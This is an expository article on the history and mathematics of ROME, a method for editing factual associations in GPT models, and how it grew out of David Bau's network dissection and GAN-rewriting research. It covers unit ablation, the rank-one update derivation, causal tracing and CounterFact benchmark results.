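# How Kevin Meng's ROME grew out of David Bau's work on rewriting generative models

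## Bau's dissection studies: finding and switching off single units

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a single fact in a language model, so that a model which placed the Space Needle in Seattle now places it in Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of one layer. The rule for computing that matrix comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image generators. That paper grew out of earlier experiments in which David Bau, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out what the individual parts of a vision network do.

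### Layers, units and weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a table of numbers (the weight matrix), and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A layer's outputs, called activations, change with the input. Each output is a unit, or neuron.

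The vision networks in Bau's studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights at every position of an image, so its output is a stack of grids. Bau treats each grid, or channel, as one unit, and a unit's values on a particular image form its activation map. In VGG-16, an image classifier that Bau examined closely, the last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a 14-by-14 map.

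A classifier turns an image into a label, whereas a generative adversarial network (GAN) produces images. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. The training images don't need labels.

GPT models are transformers, and they work on text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each one. Every layer adds two things to that vector:

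$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer, which processes each token's vector separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. An MLP layer applies the same matrices to every token, much as a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. This similarity helps explain how a technique for editing pictures of churches could be adapted to a language model.

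### Matching a unit to a concept

By the mid-2010s, several groups had found single units that seemed to respond to something recognizable, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. They mostly judged what a unit responded to by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this visual inspection with a measurement that covers every unit in a layer. Bau's motive was broader than vision. In a blog post also titled *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) wrote about keeping human comprehension and control as people build ever more complex systems.

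The method needs a large set of images in which people have already labeled what appears where. The team merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden, which has labels for more than 1,000 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. They then ran every image through a trained network, without training it further, and recorded each unit's activation map.

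Next comes a threshold. For each unit $k$ the method finds the level $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges the coarse activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above $T_k$. The result is a mask $M_k(x)$, which marks where in image $x$ the unit is unusually active. For each concept $c$ there is also a mask drawn by people, $L_c(x)$. The score is the overlap of the two, added up over the data set:

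$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1. The unit is named after its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is stricter than it looks, because a mask that covers half a percent of the pixels cannot score high against anything large. If the concept fills 5% of the pixels, the best possible score is 0.1, even when every highlighted pixel is correct. A later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), shows what a modest score can mean. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 overlaps with airplanes at an IoU of 0.09, under a slightly looser threshold of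 the top 1%. The network was trained to sort scenes into categories such as "airfield" and "hangar", without any labels for airplanes. Yet a simple threshold on this one unit separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

People did not always agree with the automatic labels. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier. In the last convolutional layer, raters found the automatic label descriptive for 71% of the units that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figure for automatic labels was only 37%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that appear there. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary will score badly even if its pattern is clear.

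The most important result concerns whether single units are worth studying at all. The 256 activations at one position of AlexNet's last convolutional layer can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. A concept could lie along one of these axes, or along a direction that mixes many units in different proportions. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as the units themselves. If they were right, a unit that matches "car" would be no more special than any other direction.

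To test this, Bau's team rotated the space by multiplying the layer's output by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which turns the axes without stretching anything. They then scored the new axes in the same way. A rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and the classifier then gives exactly the same answers as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. A chart of one such comparison in Bau's thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), shows 72 concepts for the learned units and 18 for a random set of axes.

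The learned axes are therefore more meaningful than arbitrary ones, at least in this network, but how much more depends on training. When the team added batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, while the number of interpretable units dropped markedly. The team suspected that the rescaling lets the axes rotate freely as the network learns. A network can evidently classify just as well with its concepts spread across many units, and the team acknowledged in the 2017 paper that earlier research had often found a concept aligned with a combination of several units.

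### Removing units from a classifier

An overlap score is a correlation. Later layers may use the output of a unit that activates on trees, or the activation may be a by-product that nothing downstream depends on. The direct way to tell is to force the unit to output zero, change nothing else, and see what happens.

In early work on classifiers, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which Bau co-wrote, re-examined the question, and the 2020 paper reports the effect on one class at a time. VGG-16 could tell ski resorts from all other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the four most important units for this class reduced that accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the top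 20 of 512 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Both findings can be true because an average over hundreds of classes hides the harm to a single class.

In the reverse experiment, Bau's team kept only those 20 units and set the layer's other 492 to zero. The network still recognized ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

The team picked the 20 by ranking units by how much removing each one hurt the classifier's performance on the training images, and looked up the dissection labels afterwards. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on a few units for each class and that their labels make sense, but it does not establish what the network loses when the "snow" unit is removed. Bau calls such evidence circumstantial, since nobody can ask a classifier what it perceives.

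### Making objects disappear and appear

A generator comes closer to allowing that question, because its output is a picture. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), presented at ICLR in 2019, studies units in generators. Unlike in a classifier, the unit activates before the tree appears, so a "tree unit" cannot be detecting a tree. The unit either helps draw the tree or is merely correlated with its appearance.

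The matching step is the same, except that a separate network, trained to name the object at every pixel, supplies the masks because generated pictures have no human labels. The matches were often closer than in classifiers. One unit in a generator of dining rooms overlapped with tables at an IoU of 0.34, across different colors, shapes and viewpoints, but it was one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that matched tables or parts of tables.

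Then comes the intervention. The experimenter picks a set of units $U$, runs the generator up to their layer, overrides their values, and lets the remaining layers finish the picture. Forcing the units to zero removes them (ablation). Forcing them to a high constant, the average value they take where the object is present, switches them on (insertion). If the object vanishes in the first case and appears in the second, the units cause it. The paper measures this with the average causal effect:

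$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the picture with the units on, $x_a$ is the picture with them off, and $s_c$ marks whether object $c$ is present at a given place. The average is taken over many random pictures and positions. Bau and his colleagues rescale it so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared.

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the team had to find good sets of units, and 512 units have too many possible sets of 20 to test them all. They gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1, starting from its overlap score, and used gradient descent to maximize the causal effect while keeping the coefficients low overall. The 20 units with the highest coefficients form the set. Removing units chosen this way erased more trees than removing those with the best overlap scores. A unit's overlap with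 an object is therefore related to its causal effect but distinct from it, and a researcher who wants to control the output should measure the causal effect.

Switching off units chosen by overlap alone has a sizable effect. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues used a GAN that draws outdoor scenes of churches and zeroed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 random pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new picture showed the walls and windows behind it. This suggests that the generator had computed more of the building than it needed for the visible picture, and that it handled trees and buildings separately.

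In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and his colleagues guessed that the GAN had not learned to draw a conference room without chairs. The method could also reduce flaws in the images. In about ten minutes, a person could identify 20 units associated with ugly smears. Switching those units off brought the images closer to real photographs, lowering a standard measure of the distance between them from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

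Switching on 20 door units at a point on a building usually produced a door in a size and style that suited the wall. Switching on the same units at the same strength in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect.

### The unit as the thing to change

These experiments show that the units affect the objects rather than merely accompanying them, since changing the units while holding everything else in the generator fixed changes the objects. Later researchers also overrode activations in a running network. Meng and colleagues did so in causal tracing, which they used to look for facts in GPT, but they restored a layer's whole vector at one token rather than individual units.

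The dissection studies take for granted that interventions should turn individual units up or down. Even the search with dials adjusts each unit separately and never tries a direction that mixes them, so it can show that single units are a workable place to intervene, but not that they are the best one. Some results suggested that they are imperfect. Switching off the 20 best tree units left nearly half of the tree area. In a kitchen generator, a unit that matched windows could predict with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive. When Bau and colleagues later tried to erase watermarks from generated images of churches, zeroing 30 units did not remove all of the text.

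Bau acknowledged in his 2020 paper, which summarizes this stage of the work, that dissection relies on networks developing separate, interpretable units. He treated training networks that do so more reliably as an open problem. In his thesis, he describes the idea of one neuron for one concept as a deliberate simplification, borrowed from an old doctrine that most neuroscientists no longer hold. The term "unit" has also since broadened. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for any single number that can be computed from a network's input, including directions that combine many neurons.

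Switching on units has a second limit, which would remain even if every concept had its own unit. Whether a door appears after the door units are switched on depends on the layers that follow. Bau and colleagues traced the same insertion through those layers and found that its effect grew more near buildings than near trees or sky, but they could not explain how the network suppressed it. Bau thought the place to look was the weights, which hold the rules for processing the data that activations carry through the network. Forcing a unit on or off does not change the network's rule about doors and skies.

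## Rewriting a Deep Generative Model: changing one entry in a layer's memory

Door units had almost no effect in the sky, which suggested to Bau that the generator contained something like an "if" statement in a program. In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), he recalled that after several sleepless nights of experiments, he explained this by treating a layer's weights as a memory bank in which a person can find one line and write something new into it. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* turns this idea into an editing method.

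The method changes a rule in the generator, so every image generated afterward follows the new rule. GANPaint, an earlier tool based on GAN Dissection, lets a user brush a door or a tree into one image by switching units on. In an August 2020 blog post, Bau compared using GANPaint to editing a single record in a database, and using the new method to editing the program's logic. One of his edits put hats on horses, although the training photographs showed no horse in a hat and the original generator never produced one.

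The usual way to change a trained network is fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples. A user could correct a few generated pictures by hand and then adjust all the weights until the generator reproduced the corrections, with a penalty for changing other pictures. Bau and colleagues found that a generator with so many adjustable weights quickly fits the corrected pictures without applying the change elsewhere. They therefore altered only one layer and set a target for that layer's output instead of for the finished picture. A single layer can still have more than a million weights, so they needed a theory of what those weights store to narrow the change further.

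### A matrix as a memory

The theory dates from 1972, when two researchers independently described how a matrix can store pairs of vectors. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, presented it as a way of looking up data, and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, as a model of one group of neurons connected to another. Each pair consists of a key $k$, which selects the entry, and a value $v$, which the memory should return. To store the pairs, one multiplies each value by its key, which gives a matrix, and adds the matrices together:

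$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

To look up a value, one multiplies $W$ by its key:

$$W k_j = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^T k_j)$$

The number in parentheses measures how much two keys overlap. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, it is 1 for the matching key and 0 for the rest, so the result is exactly $v_j$. If the keys overlap, parts of other values leak into the result, which Kohonen called crosstalk. In a simulation, he stored two patterns in the same 4,000 memory elements, and a key that closely resembled either pattern retrieved most of that pattern.

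A space with $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ perpendicular keys. To go beyond that number, Bau and colleagues drew on Kohonen's later work, which accepts approximate recall and picks the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \sum_i \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2$$

They hypothesize that training leaves a layer's weights in roughly this state. In a generator, the key is the list of activations at one position of the layer's input. A layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3-by-3 block of weights has keys of 512 numbers. Each value is a 3-by-3 patch of output with 256 channels, or 2,304 numbers, and the layer adds up the overlapping patches from neighboring positions. Reshaping the weights into a matrix of 2,304 rows and 512 columns leaves the computation unchanged but lets us read the layer as a table, with an entry such as "top of a tower" leading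 to "draw a pointed roof".

### Deriving the rank-one update

Suppose a user wants the key $k_*$ to return a new value $v_*$. The edited matrix $W_1$ must satisfy $W_1 k_* = v_*$ exactly, and among all matrices that do, it should have the smallest squared error on the stored pairs.

Let $K$ be the matrix whose columns are the stored keys and $V$ the matrix whose columns are their values. The original weights minimize the error without any constraint. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

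$$W_0 K K^T = V K^T$$

The new requirement adds one term, which contains a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each row of the weight matrix:

$$W_1 K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The added part is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using $W_1 k_* = v_*$ then gives the size of the change in each row:

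$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0 k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The method is practical because $V$ drops out of the formula. Nobody has a list of the key-value pairs that a trained layer stores, and the formula does not require one, provided that the original weights minimize the error. It requires only $C$, which records how the keys vary and overlap. Researchers can compute $C$ once for each layer from the activations that reach it and reuse it for every edit.

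The row vector $d = C^{-1}k_*$ also does not depend on the new value. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe $d$ as the location of one line of memory, determined by the key and the overall statistics of the keys, where the user can write any value.

### Why the formula needs the inverse of C

A small example shows what $C^{-1}$ does. Let $W_0$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, and let the stored keys be $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The user wants $(1,1)$ to return $(3,1)$ from now on, while $(1,0)$ should still return $(1,0)$. The calculation begins with

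$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and so $C^{-1}k_* = (0,1)$. The output for $(1,1)$ has to change by $(2,0)$, and the denominator in the formula for $\Lambda$ is 1, so $\Lambda = (2,0)$. The edited matrix is

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

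It turns $(1,1)$ into $(3,1)$ and leaves $(1,0)$ alone.

A simpler rule would update along the key itself, using $(1,1)$ as the row vector in place of $(0,1)$. The smallest such change that gives the right answer for $(1,1)$ produces

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix also turns $(1,1)$ into $(3,1)$, but it turns $(1,0)$ into $(2,0)$, which corrupts the other entry. The two keys share their first coordinate, so any change that acts on it affects both. Multiplying $(1,1)$ by $C^{-1}$ removes the shared part and leaves a direction perpendicular to $(1,0)$. In *Factual Association*, a set of course notes from Bau's lab, Kowshik and Feucht (2024) call the result the "unskewed" direction of the key.

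The other entry does not change in this example because there are only two keys in two dimensions. In general, an edit shifts the output for another key $k_i$ by $\Lambda\,(d^T k_i)$. A real layer receives far more than 512 different keys in 512 dimensions, so $d$ cannot be perpendicular to all the other keys. The formula minimizes the total squared error under the constraint, but a particular entry may still change.

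### From the formula to a working edit

A layer of a real generator also contains nonlinear steps after the matrix multiplication, so solving a linear equation no longer gives the right $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $d$ and search for $\Lambda$ by gradient descent, minimizing the difference between the desired value and the layer's actual output:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_{\Lambda} \lVert v_* - f(k_*; W_0 + \Lambda d^T) \rVert$$

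Here $f$ stands for the whole layer, including its nonlinear steps. ROME later returned to the closed formula, because the matrix it edits has no nonlinear step between its output and the value to be stored. For the generators, the proof of minimal interference no longer strictly applies, and the choice of $d$ rests on experiment. In most tests, the team used a variant called projected gradient descent, which adjusts all the layer's weights freely for ten steps, discards every part of the change outside the permitted direction, and repeats.

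Users specify the key and value by marking pictures instead of writing vectors. To put hats on horses, a user brushes over a rider's helmet in one generated picture, and the program records the layer's output there as the value. The user then pastes the helmet onto a horse's head in another picture, and the layer's input there becomes the key. The user also marks the heads of several other horses to show how broadly the rule should apply. The edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card.

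The marked heads give several slightly different keys, which the program has to reduce to one direction. It first rescales the space of keys by $C^{-1/2}$, so that the generator's activations vary equally in every direction, and finds the direction in which the marked keys are strongest. It then applies $C^{-1/2}$ again to convert that direction back to the original space. With a single marked key, this gives $C^{-1}k_*$, as before. Keeping several directions gives an edit of higher rank, which can change more but is less narrowly targeted.

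The program also needs a suitable layer. Treating a layer as a lookup table makes sense only if each position can be handled separately, but convolutional layers can also combine neighboring positions to form edges and shapes. To find layers where positions are largely independent, the team rendered small patches of activations in isolation and compared the results with same-sized patches cut from complete images. The two matched well in layers 6 to 11 of StyleGANv2, the generator used for most of the edits. The team edited the seventh convolutional layer for churches and the ninth for faces.

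### Turning domes into spires

The most detailed test used a StyleGANv2 model that generates images of churches. One edit replaced domes with pointed spires, and another replaced them with trees. Bau and colleagues applied each edit to 10,000 random images and used a separate network to label the pixels before and after. To measure side effects, they compared the areas outside the domes using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means no difference.

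| Method | Domes to spires: dome pixels changed | Side effects | Domes to trees: dome pixels changed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, projected gradient descent | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| Rewriting, direct search for Λ | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 |
| One layer, no restriction on direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |

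Rewriting changed more than twice as many dome pixels to the desired category as fine-tuning did, with far smaller side effects. The third row of the table shows that confining the edit to one layer was enough to change about 80% of the dome pixels, but without a restriction on direction, the edit disturbed the rest of the picture almost as much as fine-tuning did. Raters who compared pairs of pictures for realism preferred the fine-tuned version only 27.1% of the time. They still chose the unedited church over the rewritten one 63.8% of the time, so the edit did reduce realism somewhat.

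The team used a rank-ten change for the spire edit and a rank-one change for the tree edit, which changed only about half of the dome pixels. In a generator of faces, where the edit was meant to add open-mouthed smiles, rewriting raised the share of smiling faces from 78.37% to 84.37%, while fine-tuning raised it slightly more, to 85.78%. Rewriting again had smaller side effects, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning.

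These comparisons support restricting the edit to a few directions chosen from the user's examples. They do not isolate the contribution of $C^{-1}$, because none of the alternatives updates the layer along the plain key.

### Removing watermarks

The church generator had learned to imitate the watermarks on stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures it generated, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Bau and colleagues used these watermarks to compare their method directly with GAN Dissection. To apply GAN Dissection, they marked the text in ten pictures, ranked the units by how strongly each responded in the marked areas, and set the highest-ranking ones to zero. Zeroing 30 units removed all the text in the middle but left 6 watermarks at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 at the bottom and began to distort the churches.

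A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks in both places and changed little else. The team used the ten marked pictures to find the edit's direction and took the target value from one picture in which zeroing 30 units had removed the text. The edit worked better than zeroing the units, even though a rank-one change might be expected only to roughly approximate the effect.

One likely reason is that a direction can mix units in any proportion. The team had chosen the 60 units with a version of the same calculation that treats units as if they varied independently, which is equivalent to setting every off-diagonal entry of $C$ to zero. Under that assumption, the best directions are always single units. Using the full matrix $C$ accounts for correlations between units and removes the dissection studies' restriction to single units.

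### Rules that resisted editing

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues reversed a rule about light. A kitchen generator drew reflections on tabletops when a window was present. After a rank-one change to one layer, adding a window made the reflections weaker. The team used 15 pairs of scenes, with and without bright windows, and tried every layer to find the one where a rank-one change came closest to the target. They found the direction of the change by optimization instead of calculating it from a key. The result is therefore evidence that a rank-one change can reverse a rule linking distant parts of a picture, but little evidence about whether $C^{-1}k_*$ is the right way to find that change. The paper illustrates the reversal with sample pictures and gives no success rate.

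Other rules were harder to change. Removing glasses from faces took a rank-three edit, which left the side pieces of some frames and the distortion from the lenses. In *Rewriting Generative Networks*, a talk on the method, Bau (2020) called putting a door in the sky "a difficult case". MIT News reported that some of the team's attempts had failed, and Bau acknowledged in his thesis that the method can change only some kinds of rules.

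One of the clearest limits of the 2020 method is in changing shapes. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) asked users to drag parts of a few generated pictures into new positions, for example to give cats long ears, and tried to make the generator apply the new shape in all its pictures. The 2020 method did not change the shapes, and the team thought this was because it was designed for copying and pasting. On cats, the average mismatch between its outlines and the intended ones was 9.75 with a rank-one edit and 8.98 with rank 50, compared with 5.07 for a new method that trained a rank-50 change directly on the warped pictures. The team confirmed that a low-rank change to one layer is enough for such edits, but ranks of 1 and 5 were too low to give the ears sharp new shapes. The idea that one rule occupies one line of memory therefore fits some edits much better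 than others.

### Towards other kinds of models

At the end of the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues predicted that rewriting rules in other kinds of generative models would become increasingly attractive, and named the language model GPT-3 and the audio model WaveNet as examples.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau, adapted the method first to image classifiers, in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). A classifier produces no image to paste into, so they used a pair of images to get the key and value. They replaced the road in a photograph of a police van with the texture of snow. The layer's input for the snowy road became the key, and its output for the original road became the value. After the edit, the network should process snow on a road as if it were asphalt.

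Santurkar and colleagues used this one pair to edit VGG-16, the classifier that Bau had dissected, and tested it on real photographs of vehicles in snow. The edited classifier made fewer mistakes on several kinds of vehicle, even though the only example had been a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example brought no improvement. The edit could have made the classifier worse at recognizing things that belong in snow, such as skis, but on 246 standard test images containing snow, accuracy fell only from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images.

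Later work suggests that the theory of memory explains only part of this success. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested edited classifiers on blurred and otherwise corrupted images. Every editing method made the classifiers less robust, although rewriting damaged VGG-16's general performance less than fine-tuning a single layer did. They also tried low-rank edits without deriving the direction from an associative memory, and concluded that part of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the low rank itself. But these simpler edits performed poorly on corrupted images of the concept they were meant to change, which suggests that the calculated direction also helps.

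## ROME: the same update applied to facts in GPT

Bau then applied the method to two language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with Kevin Meng, a student at MIT, and two other colleagues. They kept the editing formula but had to replace the steps around it, because text has no image region, such as a horse's head, for a user to select with a brush. They had to work out where the network stores a fact about the Space Needle, and which vector would represent "it is in Paris".

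### What the papers record about ROME's origin

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, the first version of the ROME paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) credit the 2020 paper with the closed formula for inserting a new pair into a linear associative memory. On their project page, they write that they "adopt the rank-one memory editing framework" and apply it to language models. Meng and Bau share first authorship. Bau worked on the paper as a student and then a postdoc in the labs of Antonio Torralba and Martin Wattenberg. Torralba had supervised Bau's thesis on dissection and co-written the 2020 paper.

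ROME cites none of the dissection studies, so their influence was less direct, coming through the 2020 paper and Bau himself. Meng had a different background, and his website lists earlier papers on automated fact-checking. This history is an interpretation of the papers and their credits, not a first-hand account of how the project began. Kowshik and Feucht give much the same history in their notes from Bau's lab, where they go straight from the example of hats on horses to the question of whether the same mathematics could help explain how language models retrieve facts.

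### Causal tracing

In the generator, the user showed the program where to look. For GPT, Meng and colleagues devised a search procedure called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt several times. The prompt might be "The Space Needle is in the city of". The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every activation. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens to hide which landmark the prompt is about. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues did this to the Space Needle prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" fell from 92.3% to 0.1%.

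The third run repeats the noise but puts back one saved vector, for one token at one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there. The gain in probability is the vector's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h_i^{(l)}\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of the places that carry the answer.

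Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, could complete correctly. The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of the token vectors, and they ran each prompt with ten different samples of it. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, brought the answer back, as expected. Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also brought it back, which was a surprise. For the Space Needle, this token is the fragment "le".

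The average effect at this early site peaked at layer 15. The paper's main text gives this peak as 8.7 percentage points, but figures in an appendix imply about 6.5. Depending on which figure is used, restoring a single vector recovered between a third and a half of the probability lost to the noise.

In a lecture in February 2026, Bau demonstrated the effect on GPT-J without any noise. He copied the vector for "Davis" in a sentence about Miles Davis onto "Ma" in a sentence about the instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays. When he copied a vector from the first layer, the model favored neither the cello nor the trumpet, as if someone had asked about a "Yo-Yo Davis". When he copied one from around layer 12, the model switched from the cello to the trumpet. Copying in the last layers changed nothing. Bau said this was because the information about the musician had already moved to a later token.

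Meng and colleagues also restored the attention and MLP contributions to these vectors separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token, with a peak around layer 17, while attention mattered most at the end of the prompt, around layer 32.

In a further test, Meng and his colleagues restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the vector at an early layer then had much less effect, while restoring it at a later layer worked about as well as before. The middle MLP layers therefore help turn the subject's name into information that the rest of the model can use.

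Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store the model's facts. In their account, the subject goes in as a key, facts about it come out as a value, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a particular fact equally well.

Tracing restores activations without changing the weights, so it shows where an answer becomes available but gives only indirect evidence of which weights store it. The ten-layer windows also make the location less precise. The decisive token was not always the last one in the subject's name. For "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was not "Electric". In GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2, and the team said attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those models.

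### Three steps from a fact to a weight change

ROME edits the second of the two matrices in an MLP layer. For GPT-2 XL, the team chose layer 18, near the center of the layers where tracing had found MLP effects. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to predict "Paris".

**The key.** The model reads the subject's name, and ROME records the activations between the layer's two matrices at the last token of the name. These activations vary with the words that come before, so ROME puts 20 short pieces of text, generated by the model itself, in front of the name and takes the average:

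$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + \text{“Space Needle”})$$

Without these prefixes, ROME's overall score on the team's benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The marked horses' heads served a similar purpose in 2020.

**The value.** With no picture to copy a value from, Meng and colleagues search for one by gradient descent. They look for a vector $z$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if it took the place of the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token:

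$$v_* = \arg\min_z \; -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid p) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt about the Space Needle's location, and $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place. The second term penalizes any change in how the model completes another prompt, $p'$, which reads "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

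Once both vectors are known, the formula from 2020 gives the new weight matrix directly. The team computed the matrix $C$ from 100,000 activations sampled across all tokens in Wikipedia articles, not just names. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

ROME uses optimization to find the target value, then calculates the weight change from that value algebraically. The edits to image generators required a search over the weights themselves.

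This also means that a successful edit proves less. The search has already found a vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", so the model is expected to answer "Paris" once the layer returns that vector. In the generators, the value was normally one the network had produced itself, whereas ROME's may be unlike anything the layer would normally output. Tests are more informative when they use prompts that were not used in the search.

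### Testing edits with CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test such edits. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. Paraphrases test generalization. After the edit, GPT should complete "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to" with Rome. Neighbors, which are other subjects that share the original fact, test specificity. The Louvre, for example, should stay in Paris. The team chose neighbors because their keys are likely to resemble the edited subject's key, so a linear edit should damage them most.

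The choice of unrelated facts affects how clearly specificity scores separate the methods. On GPT-2 Large, ROME scored 22.5 and a constrained form of fine-tuning scored 22.4 on zsRE, an older question-answering test that draws its unrelated facts at random. With CounterFact's neighbors, ROME scored 73.4 and constrained fine-tuning scored 61.5.

The table gives the main results from the first version of the paper, as percentages. The first two columns for each model show how often it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and the third shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for a neighbor. Both kinds of fine-tuning changed a single MLP layer, and the constrained kind limited how far any weight could move. MEND trains a second network to turn a training gradient into a small weight change.

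| Method | GPT-2 XL: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors | GPT-J: edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 94.3 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 88.6 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 93.6 | 79.4 |

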